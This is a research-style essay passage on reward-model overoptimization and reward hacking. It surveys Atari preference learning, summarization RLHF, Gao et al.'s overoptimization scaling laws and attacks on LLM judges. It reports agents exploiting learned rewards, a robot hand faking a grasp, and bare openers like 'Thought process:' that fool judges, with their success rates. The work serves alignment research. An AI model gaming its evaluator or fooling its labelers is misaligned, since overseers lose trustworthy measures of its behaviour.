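4. The organizers publish the attacks every week, and each new defense has to withstand all the earlier ones.
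5. The first defense to survive for 90 days wins half of the prize money. The other half goes to attackers.

Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explained that the human judges allow attackers to submit arbitrary images instead of slightly modified test images.

Before opening the contest, the organizers wanted someone to submit a model that withstood three fixed attacks in a warm-up. Two of these altered pixels without using the model's gradient, and the third rotated and shifted the image. Brown and colleagues expected many uninteresting entries that would withstand only these attacks.

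The contest's code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists the results. In January 2019, a model by Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li scored between 95% and 100% on every attack. That December, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted one that scored 100% on all of them. The organizers wrote that they were checking the entry and preparing to launch the full contest, but it apparently never opened. A copy of the page at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates their notice to April 2020 and the repository's last change to September 17, 2020. Good First Issue's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* listing still showed the same date for the last change in December 2025.

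The reply to Gilmer and colleagues produced a good test that nobody ran. Qin and Uesato's model withstood three attacks announced in advance, doing better than earlier entries, but this doesn't show how it would have fared against people who could study it and submit anything they liked. In 2023, *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* reported that there was still no effective defense against unrestricted adversarial examples outside toy settings.

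Even a defense that won the contest might not have reassured someone who wanted to train an agent against it. An attack counted only if the picture clearly showed a bird or a bicycle, so a model could label colored static a bird with complete confidence and still win. An agent rewarded for producing images that the model labels as birds could then produce static. Such fooling images, which the contest excluded, resemble the failure that the safety argument predicts more closely than misread photographs do.

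### Measuring Goodhart failures directly

In *The Goodhart Game*, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that people interested in alignment should stop using adversarial examples as a stand-in for Goodhart's law, and called the two problems only "vaguely analogous". In an adversarial attack, someone looks for an input that the model handles badly. Under Goodhart's law, the AI system selects an input to maximize something, without looking for errors. He saw little similarity beyond the fact that this input may also happen to be one the model gets wrong.

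He also thought that solving adversarial examples completely would amount to getting every answer right. Suppose your model is right 99% of the time, an attacker's model is right 99.9% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The attacker looks for inputs on which the two models disagree. If there are only two possible labels, your model is wrong in about ten out of eleven disagreements, so the attacker can find your model's errors without knowing how it works. The evidence on transfer discussed earlier shows that errors are often related in practice, which would make this attack less efficient.

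John_Maxwell proposed a different test. A program receives examples of inputs and their values under a hidden function, which stands in for what people want. It then picks the input it predicts has the highest value. Its score depends on regret, the difference between the function's true maximum and the true value of the input it picked.

He suggested several changes to make the game more like the problem facing an AI system:

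- Most inputs have negative values, and the program may abstain for a value of 0. It then has a reason to choose something acceptable and to do nothing when in doubt.
- Some of the example values are wrong.
- The program has to choose from a region with few or no examples, since an AI system can't always repeat the best action it has seen.

The usual adversarial attack is then an odd special case in which the program has only two options and someone has picked them after inspecting its model. John_Maxwell thought this situation would rarely arise. He also suspected that more options could make Goodhart's law easier to overcome, because the program could stick to an input already known to be good.

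His distinction between an attacker and an optimizer is correct, but its importance depends on how the errors are distributed. Take the earlier example of choosing among 1,000 candidates with independent, normally distributed errors. An attacker who picks the candidate with the largest error gets an error of about 3.24 and an average true value of 0. An optimizer who picks the candidate with the highest score gets an error of about 2.3, roughly 70% of the attacker's, and a true value of about 2.3. If the errors instead follow a Cauchy distribution, the attacker and the optimizer nearly always pick the same candidate, because the one with the largest error also has the highest score.

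A regret game could help tell these cases apart for real learned models. One commenter worried that training programs to do well at it would take a lot of compute, because each training example would itself involve training a model. John_Maxwell replied that people could also use the game just to compare methods, such as quantilization and its competitors. The results would still depend on which hidden functions the organizers chose. Optimizers would probably look safe on smooth functions, but they would look dangerous on functions full of traps.

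### How an agent in training searches

Another objection is that an agent in training searches differently from an attacker who follows the gradient into every pixel. In reinforcement learning, a common form of the update to the agent's weights is:

Δθ ∝ (R(y) − b) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y)

Here y is the behavior, R(y) is the evaluator's score, b is a typical score, and π_θ(y) is the probability that a policy with weights θ produces y. If the score is higher than b, the update makes y more likely. The gradient passes through the policy, whose weights the developers are training, and the evaluator contributes only the score. This differs from the attack on the panda in four ways.

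| | Attacker on an image classifier | Agent training against a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Often the weights and the gradient | Scores for the behaviors it has tried |
| Input space | Every pixel | Whatever its weights and environment let it produce |
| Amount of search | From one step to thousands of steps per image | Every scored behavior in a training run |
| Starting point | A correctly classified picture, or noise | A policy that may already behave well |

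The difference in access matters less than it seems, because an attack can succeed without the gradient. Neither of the pixel attacks in the bird-or-bicycle warm-up used it. One undefended network was right on every clean picture where it did not abstain, but its accuracy fell to 1.6% under one attack and 4.0% under the other.

Training still can't reinforce a behavior that it never samples. If a policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing some exploit, a run of a million samples has only about a 0.1% chance of including it. But this protects the evaluator only if the exploit is all or nothing. If partial versions also score well, training first makes those more common and then samples more extreme ones. Doubling the odds of the full exploit thirty times raises them from one in a billion to about even.

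Restricting the input space can help much more. When the warm-up attack could only rotate and shift the pictures, the same undefended network still got 92.2% right. But another undefended network scored only 49.5%, and two small networks trained on handwritten digits scored 0%. The protection therefore depends on the model as well as on whether the agent has to move real objects or can write almost any text.

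On the amount of search, *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The researchers trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Starting from random weights, it was winning decisively after 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or 6% against a version hardened against such attacks. An agent evidently doesn't have to be generally more capable than a system to learn how to exploit it. But KataGo was an opponent, not an evaluator, and it did not learn while the adversary was training. The adversary also actually won its games, whereas an agent that exploits a reward model only appears to do well.

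The starting point may be the most useful difference, because developers can control it. They can begin with a language model that already writes sensible answers and penalize it for moving too far from them. The usual KL penalty grows as the model's output probabilities diverge from those of the original, which makes strange inputs harder for a search to reach. According to *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, however, developers needed the penalty because reward models still gave high scores to gibberish. Defenders of the analogy can therefore cite the need for a penalty as support for their view, even if critics can reply that the penalty works. A strong penalty also makes it harder to learn tasks that require behavior very different from the original model's.

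Restrictions on the input space and the starting point weaken the inference from attackers to agents, but the lack of a gradient barely weakens it. Experiments that train against an evaluator while varying these conditions can show how much each one matters.

### Exploits that people get to correct

Another difference from most attacks is that people can keep correcting the evaluator while the agent trains, as Leike and colleagues recommended. Gilmer and colleagues had stressed how much the order of play matters. If the attacker has to choose a method first, the defender can collect examples and train on them, but if the defender goes first, the attacker can adapt to the finished model. Fresh labels during training let people update the reward model in response to the agent, although the agent then adapts again.

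*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* gives reasons to doubt that responding to exploits is enough. The essay rates alignment methods by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper model used to align it. It rates training against a learned reward model as high risk, because training rewards the main system for getting high scores from the helper. Debate and other methods that help people supervise stronger systems get the same rating. Imitating human demonstrations is safer because the system gains nothing from an exploit, but its performance is limited to around the human level.

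Helpers that only inspect a finished system create a weaker incentive to fool them. Still, if a system fails the inspection, developers will probably adjust the training and try again rather than discard something so expensive. After several rounds, they may select a system that fools the helper. The essay's example is adversarial training of image classifiers, which produced networks that resisted the usual attacks but were still vulnerable to adversarial examples computed on another model.

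The essay warns that the main system might find exploits faster than people can label them, or learn to fool the people as well. For example, a simulated robot hand once learned to look as if it were grasping an object. The essay's subjective estimates, made in 2023, were a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, a 45% chance that it would happen afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never happen. "Solved" here meant only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

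A commenter replied that reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't require a robust reward model, because any exploit will turn up among the outputs that people review, and the reward model will learn from their corrections. The reward model only has to be right about what the current agent tends to produce, and each batch of labels makes it safe to optimize a little further. On this view, poor robustness only lowers sample efficiency, so developers need more human labels to get the same result. The commenter added that larger models seemed to need fewer labels, and that commercial pressure would encourage further improvement.

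A defender of the essay partly agreed, but thought the number of labels needed could become enormous. That number depends on how far each correction generalizes. Suppose a reward model has 20 independent weaknesses that an agent can combine freely. If one label fixes a weakness everywhere, 20 labels are enough. If each label fixes only the exact combination people saw, covering every combination takes 2²⁰ labels, or about a million. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, retraining helped a lot on ImageNet after one round but hardly at all on MNIST after many. The defender also pointed out that deliberate adversarial training had not made models robust, and saw no reason why the accidental version in human feedback would do better.

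They also disagreed about how harmful an uncorrected exploit would be. The commenter thought that an agent exploiting its reward model would mostly be less useful. The commenter expected the problem to appear early, because an agent doesn't need to be clever to exploit the model, and thought companies would want to fix it. The commenter was more worried about agents that fool the people giving the labels, which a robust reward model would not prevent. The defender replied that even a temporary mistake could reward a part of the system that works against its developers. Later corrections might remove that part, or they might teach it to avoid detection.

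The defender suggested a way to avoid such mistakes and measure the work needed to do so. Developers would train the agent for a while, collect human feedback on the result, return the agent to its earlier state, update the reward model, and repeat until people approved of the outcome. The agent they kept would never have received a reward for an exploit that people had noticed. The extra time and labels would show how much work the reward model's weakness adds. If that amount stayed roughly constant as agents improved, the commenter would have a good case. If it grew much faster than the benefits of further training, developers would be tempted to use fewer labels and accept the risk.

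The commenter also mentioned direct preference optimization, which trains a model on people's comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. This removes one thing that an agent could exploit. But the commenter acknowledged that developers who use AI systems to help judge the answers would still be optimizing against a learned model.

*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* makes a more general argument against relying on corrections. Developers who patch each flaw as they find it and then relax are assuming that nothing more powerful than them is looking for similar flaws. The essay compares them to prison guards who start watching one office to stop prisoners from tunneling there, while the prisoners work hard in that office and dig somewhere else. In reply, a commenter suggested trying not to create a powerful adversary. Developers would still need a very low failure rate, but their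 safeguards would not have to withstand a strong search for weaknesses.

### Agents that aren't trying to get a high score

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, developed a version of that reply in two 2022 essays, the first written with Garrett Baker. He was even more pessimistic about evaluators than Goodfellow was. He gave about a 95% chance that people would fail to train an evaluator secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about a 90% chance even if the evaluator was somewhat smarter than the agent. He concluded that nobody should build an agent whose goal is to get a high score from an evaluator.

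His main example is a mother who wants her child to work hard and behave well. She could make the child care about those things directly, or about whether she would judge that the child is doing them. At first, the two children act the same. But suppose she has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously overrates any plan that involves being near him. The child who cares about her judgment will start spending time around the gym teacher. As that child gets smarter, it will find bigger flaws in her judgment, and eventually something absurd that she would rate at ten million. The other child has no reason to look for these flaws, because finding them wouldn't help it work hard.

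Turner pointed out that the problem doesn't get much easier with simple goals. A superintelligent agent that searches all possible plans for the highest rating would exploit even an evaluator of flower planting. He took this as a sign that the difficulty comes from the design rather than the complexity of human values, because one part of the system searches for plans that fool another part, which has to resist being fooled. He thought it better to avoid that conflict than to keep strengthening the evaluator.

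Turner did not object to all uses of an evaluator. A person who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that feels best is using an evaluator, but isn't searching for the plan that would produce the strongest possible feeling. Someone choosing among three research projects who is grumpy while considering one of them may choose poorly, but probably not disastrously. Turner also accepted that developers could use an evaluator's scores in training to make an agent care about something else.

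That last point limits how far Turner's argument answers Goodfellow's. Goodfellow was describing the search that training performs, which may reinforce the wrong behavior regardless of the agent's goals. Turner's proposal would prevent a second search, in which the trained agent deliberately looks for further mistakes. His proposal also depends on finding a way to make an agent care about the right thing, and he offered only a possible starting point for that.

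In a later online discussion about whether alignment requires adversarial robustness, one participant argued that any capable planner will carry out this second search anyway. The participant described an agent in which one network proposes actions, another predicts their consequences, and a third, the value network, estimates how good those consequences would be. The agent explores many futures and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the value network overrates some strange outcome, the rest of the agent will in effect search for it. The participant couldn't think of any realistic design for a powerful reinforcement-learning agent that would avoid this, but exempted the language models of the time because they did not plan this way.

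Another participant, who linked to Turner's essays, replied that an agent also chooses how to plan. An agent that has learned to value diamonds will have learned that studying geology helps it get them. It has no similar reason to search its own idea of a diamond for loopholes. It may also know that some ways of planning produce plans that look impressive but are mistaken, and avoid planning in those ways, as a sensible person avoids paying someone to write the most convincing-looking plan.

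The first participant was not persuaded, because the agent has to recognize success to judge which ways of planning have worked, and it could get that wrong too. Suppose the agent's value network mistakes a cheap material for diamond. The agent would then see making that material as an efficient way to make diamonds. Training might have removed every such mistake possible in the training environment, but a new environment could make others possible.

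They also disagreed about whether training would discourage the agent from looking for exploits. The first participant imagined an agent that finds a new exploit every 100 training steps and benefits from it for 50 steps, until human feedback corrects the value network. The correction changes the network's estimate of that exploit but may never penalize the habit of looking for exploits, so the occasional rewards could sustain the habit. The other participant expected the habit to lose influence gradually, because the parts of the agent that make real diamonds would be rewarded much more consistently.

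Neither of them had experimental evidence, but KataGo provides a little. It plans by searching through possible moves and evaluating the positions with a neural network, so it searches against its own learned estimates. If such a search always led a planner to its own errors, more search should have made KataGo worse. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* reports the opposite for one adversary, which won 99% of its games when KataGo did not search but lost when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. A later adversary still won 76% of its games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

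But Go is an unusually favorable case, because KataGo can compute exactly what each move does to the board, and a deeper search can often show that an estimate was wrong. An agent planning in the real world has to predict consequences with another learned model, which may also have errors. A more relevant experiment would give a planner a learned model of its environment and a value network with known errors, then gradually increase its planning time. If Turner's side is right, an agent that chooses how to plan should mostly avoid the errors, while one that takes the highest-rated plan should find more of them.

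## Whether ordinary training finds a reward model's errors

Goodfellow's claim about training is easier to test than the disputed question of whether a trained agent would look for exploits. Researchers can train an agent on a learned reward as usual, without asking it to fool the reward model, and track its performance on a second measure that isn't used in training. If he was right, the learned reward should keep rising while the second measure levels off or falls.

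### Atari agents and frozen reward models

The first result of this kind was a side finding. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A network called the reward predictor learned to assign rewards to moments of play so that the totals matched these choices. If the totals for two clips are r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

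e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

so a lead of 2 corresponds to a chance of 88%. The agent trained to maximize the predicted reward. Meanwhile new comparisons kept arriving, and the predictor learned from those too.

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. In one version, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, and that repeated the same shots in extremely long rallies. A program that knew the real score made the comparisons in these tests, so bad labels did not cause the problem. The researchers explained that an agent's behavior changes as it learns, so a predictor that has seen only early play captures only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, which may be why the predictor learned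 to penalize losing points but not to reward winning them.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested reward models under more favorable conditions. They trained agents on nine games, using human demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons collected throughout training. They then froze the reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. One agent had already learned to play well with this reward model, so the second should have had an easier time.

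The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Leike and colleagues later reproduced these runs, in which the predicted reward climbed while the real score plummeted. Timing was part of the problem. The learned rewards tracked the real score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and in some games an agent could exploit rewards that came slightly too early or too late.

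The prediction came true in three of the nine games. The researchers had chosen those three because good play is very hard to discover in them without demonstrations. When good play is that hard to discover, a search may well find a way to exploit the reward model's errors first.

When the reward model kept learning alongside the agent, Ibarz and colleagues found no persistent exploitation in any game, although the real score sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose. Once an exploit became common in the agent's play, it appeared in the clips chosen for comparison, and the new labels corrected the reward model. This supports the view that human feedback can repair a reward model as fast as an agent exploits it. The repairs also took little labeling time. Labeling 6,800 comparisons takes about nine hours at the researchers' estimate of 750 an hour, and those comparisons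 cover less than 1% of what the agent did.

But most of those labels came from a program with access to the real score. When people labeled instead, the agents did clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Pong and Breakout, the labelers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. More labels of the same kind would not have fixed this, because the reward model had correctly learned what the labelers preferred.

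### Summaries that people liked less

An Atari game has a real score to check against, but for most writing tasks the check has to come from people. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on people's comparisons of summaries, then used reinforcement learning to produce summaries that it scored highly. The full reward for a summary y of a post x was

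R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy being trained writes this summary, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model writes it. The constant β sets the penalty's strength. If a summary becomes 100 times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty lowers its reward by 4.6β. Stiennon and colleagues wanted this KL penalty to keep the policy from settling on one kind of summary, and to keep its output close to the summaries the reward model was trained on.

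With the penalty, people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those by the posts' own authors 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. But when Stiennon and colleagues kept optimizing against a fixed reward model, people eventually liked the summaries less, so the pattern from the Atari games appeared in language models too.

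Even the successful models did well partly because they had learned to write longer summaries. After the researchers corrected for length, people's preference for the models' summaries over the posters' own fell by about 5 percentage points, though they still preferred the largest model's about 65% of the time. A longer summary can cover more of the post, so it's debatable whether this counts as an exploit.

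### A reward model in place of people

Collecting enough human judgments to trace the whole rise and fall would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of people. They called this 6-billion-parameter model the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, always marking the answer with the higher score as the better one. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

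They optimized with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights, and with best-of-n selection, which leaves them unchanged. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a question and the program returns the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means more optimization pressure.

To put both methods on one scale, they measured how far the policy had moved from where it began. If π₀(y) is the probability of an answer y under the starting policy and π(y) is its probability after optimization, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

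KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sum runs over all possible answers and the logarithm is natural. For each answer that the new policy gives, one asks how many times likelier it has become, takes the logarithm, and averages. If a policy stops giving seven-eighths of its old answers and keeps the rest in their old proportions, each remaining answer becomes eight times as likely, and the KL divergence is log 8, or about 2.1.

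For best-of-n, nobody needs to estimate this from samples. Give each possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the starting policy's answers that it beats on the proxy. Before selection, every rank is equally likely. After selection, an answer of rank u is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before, because it has to beat n − 1 rivals. Averaging the logarithm of that factor gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

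which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Sixty times as much sampling therefore moves the policy only a little further.

Gao and colleagues measured distance as the square root of the KL divergence, d. This scale is convenient partly because the highest of n normal draws grows roughly in proportion to d. In the benign case from the discussion of Goodhart's law, where quality and errors are normally distributed, a plot of true quality against d would be close to a straight line, so any downward bend is a sign of something worse than that case.

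### The rise and fall of the gold score

The plots did bend. With R(d) as the gain in gold score over the starting policy, the formulas that fitted best were

- R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n
- R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. In both formulas, a sets the early gain and b sets how strongly optimization eventually backfires.

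The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the score peaks at d = a/2b, where it has risen by a²/4b. It returns to its starting value at d = a/b, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it has risen by b·e^(a/b − 1). It returns to its starting value at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out.

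To see what this means in practice, take best-of-n with invented constants, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Ten samples bring most of the available gain. Sampling 60,000 answers, far past the peak, would lose a third of that gain, and losing all of it would take about 160,000 times the ideal number of samples. Best-of-n works even when the number of samples is far from ideal because d grows slowly with n.

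It is easier to optimize too far with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If their formula holds that far out, a run that lasts 2.7 times as long as it takes to reach the peak will lose everything it gained, whatever a and b are. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5 and falls to zero when d reaches 12.2.

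Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold scores well when they sampled up to 60,000 answers. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after trying several others, and it can't be right near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Neither formula describes the proxy's own score, which they could not model satisfactorily. This is a problem for developers, who in practice see only the proxy score.

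The curves are also smooth, which is somewhat reassuring, since a developer who occasionally checks with people should notice the decline before it gets bad. But smoothness isn't guaranteed. In 2022, Alexander Pan and colleagues reported abrupt transitions in some environments, though they used handwritten proxies. Gao and colleagues warned that their own trends might not hold once systems can manipulate a proxy on purpose.

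### What moved the peak

Larger proxies held up better. As the number of parameters rose, b fell smoothly for both methods, while a hardly changed for reinforcement learning. Because b sits in an exponent in the formula for the peak, a modest fall in b can change the peak a lot. In the reinforcement learning example, cutting b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raises it from 1.8 to 3.1. Gao and colleagues read the fall in b as a steady improvement in the reward model's robustness. The largest proxies may still have contained Yudkowsky's "weird squiggles", but it took more optimization for the errors to outweigh the gains.

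More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training a proxy on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made almost no difference, whereas training it on 8,000 different ones clearly helped.

Gao and colleagues trained language models of two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one wrote better answers from the start and so gained less from training, but both reached their highest gold score at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Goodfellow's argument suggests that a more capable agent will be better at exploiting its reward model. Gao and colleagues found no sign of this, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models were weak by 2026 standards.

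Their result for the KL penalty bears on the earlier dispute over how much the penalty protects a reward model. In these experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping the run early. It also raised the proxy score at any given distance without raising the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more generally, the penalty protects against overoptimization only by limiting how far the policy moves.

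Comparing the two methods shows a weakness of KL divergence as a measure of optimization. Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement, and the same damage. A policy can change a lot in ways unrelated to the reward, or change only a little and still exploit the reward model's errors. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

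### Which kind of Goodhart failure

Gao and colleagues used their curves to ask which of Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms was at work. If the noise had been independent and normal, the optimizer's curse would have inflated the proxy score, but the gold score would have kept rising too. The gold score fell, so either the noise must have had heavier tails or a different mechanism must have been at work.

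They interpreted *a* as reflecting regressional Goodhart, or selection for noise, and *b* as mostly reflecting extremal Goodhart, as answers move beyond what the proxy's training data covered. They gave the example of a reward model that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keeps rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. This interpretation is plausible, but they inferred it from the shape of the curves rather than by examining individual errors.

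### The gold model makes mistakes too

One of their examples shows how strange it is to treat a reward model as the truth. The language model was asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top-scoring answer was about a tornado whose winds are full of sharp debris. The proxy gave it 0.90 and the gold model gave it −0.34, a clear case of overoptimization. Out of 30,000, the proxy's top-scoring answer was about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model gave it 0.55, higher than the sponge.

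Most people would say the sponge is the right answer, so by the end the search had found something that fooled both models. In the experiment, this counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that reward models may make correlated errors, and that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Both problems suggest that real overoptimization could be worse than their curves show, since the gold model's scores won't reflect the damage from any errors it shares with the proxy.

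### Updating the reward model

All of these proxies were fixed. To estimate what updating would do, Gao and colleagues imagined splitting a reinforcement learning run of total distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, each stage contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the total is

R(d) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Updating the reward model adds b·d·log k compared with a single run. This reduces only the damage that b describes, because a fresh reward model still has ordinary noise.

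The formula puts the peak k times as far out and makes it k times as high, so ten reward models would bring ten times the benefit of one. That is implausible, and Gao and colleagues noted that the result can hold only up to some value of k. The assumption that a stays the same is especially doubtful, since the easy improvements presumably come first. Still, the formula matches the Atari experiments in the direction of the effect. A fixed reward model is much easier to exploit than one that keeps learning from the agent's latest behavior.

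This evidence is less useful for judging how much updating the reward model helps with modern language models. The Atari agents' labeler could see the true score and noticed every exploit in the clips, but people comparing two long essays will miss some.

### Later tests of the curves

Overoptimization also occurs with direct preference optimization and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts on the finished answers to measure quality. Quality again rose and then fell, and the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. For overoptimization to occur, it seems to be enough that the policy learns from a limited set of comparisons and then moves far from where it started.

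Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K, and the developers have M comparisons. A number p between 0 and 1 describes how widely each comparison applies across questions. They proved that no method can gain more than

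σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of K and the logarithm sets the limit. If the policy can move freely, the limit depends only on the amount of data, and adding a little more data barely raises it. Because the limit grows with the square root of a logarithm, doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, so a developer with a thousand comparisons would need about a trillion. The formula also suggests that developers should let the policy move further only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

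Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers per question. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the data can't really distinguish between the two, but they rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. When noise flipped a third of the labels, the fit was a little worse, at about 95% to 96%. Aouad and colleagues left tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

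Their proof helps to explain why the gold score falls at all. It uses an ideal proxy, which assigns each answer its expected true reward given all the comparisons. Any policy that optimizes this proxy receives, on average, exactly the reward that the proxy predicts, so more optimization may stop helping but never lowers the average true reward. An answer unlike anything in the comparisons gets an average score, because the comparisons provide no information about it. Real reward models are networks that extrapolate to such answers instead, like the speed predictor that gave an extreme speed for a 10,000-horsepower car. In principle, a reward model that was properly cautious about unfamiliar answers would avoid the fall even with limited data, but nobody has shown how to train one that stays cautious about every answer a policy might produce.

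### Language models as judges

Since then, many developers have replaced small reward models with general-purpose language models. The language model is given a question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and judges whether the two answers agree. Such a judge ought to be hard to fool, because it has the correct answer.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered by accident that ordinary training can find a judge's errors without anyone attacking the judge. They were training a language model by reinforcement learning, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, when the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence rose sharply. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

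Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such responses, including a lone colon and a blank space, on a range of judges. On a dataset of factual and commonsense questions, these are the percentages of empty responses that each judge accepted as correct:

| Judge | Average over ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 55.0% | 73.8% |
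| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Whether training collapses presumably depends on how these rates compare with the share of problems the policy can solve. If a policy solves 40% of its problems but can get credit for 70% by writing a few words, reinforcement learning will favor writing those words. If they get credit for only 4%, it mostly won't, unless the policy learns to recognize the questions on which they work. The better judges of 2025 were thus much safer to train against, though not on every kind of question. On a second dataset, o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time.

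The larger Qwen and LLaMA models did worse than the smaller ones, which is the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found for proxies. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on LLM judges, reports that judges tend to solve the question themselves instead of assessing the answer they were given, and that larger models do this more. This may be why the larger models did worse. It would also fit another of Zhao and colleagues' results, that removing the question from the judge's instructions made the judge considerably harder to fool. Asking the judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help. Zhao and colleagues had much more success retraining a judge on examples of empty answers.

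The survey also covers deliberate attacks. JudgeDeceiver uses optimization to construct text that manipulates a judge's verdict, and another attack has a model insert emojis into its answers so that a judge fails to recognize harmful content. These attacks show that the errors exist, but they are little evidence of whether training would find them. The collapsed training run is better evidence, although it is a single case. Training may have found the error so easily because many ordinary solutions begin with an opener like "Thought process:". The policy already wrote these words and only had to learn to stop after them.

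### What the exploits look like

The fooling images were meaningless to people, and the bare openers are a close equivalent in text. But most of the exploits in these experiments were more ordinary. The Pong agent played competent but pointless rallies, the summaries got longer, and the answer about the tornado was fluent but wrong.

Part of the difference comes from how far each method can move from the starting policy. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under that policy. If a language model would write a certain string of gibberish once in a trillion answers, the best of 60,000 will almost never be that string, however highly the proxy would score it. The exploits that remain are faults that already appear occasionally in the model's answers. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and can reach nonsense if each step earns a bit more reward. A KL penalty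 or early stopping keeps the trained policy closer to the starting one, so its exploits are more like those occasional faults.

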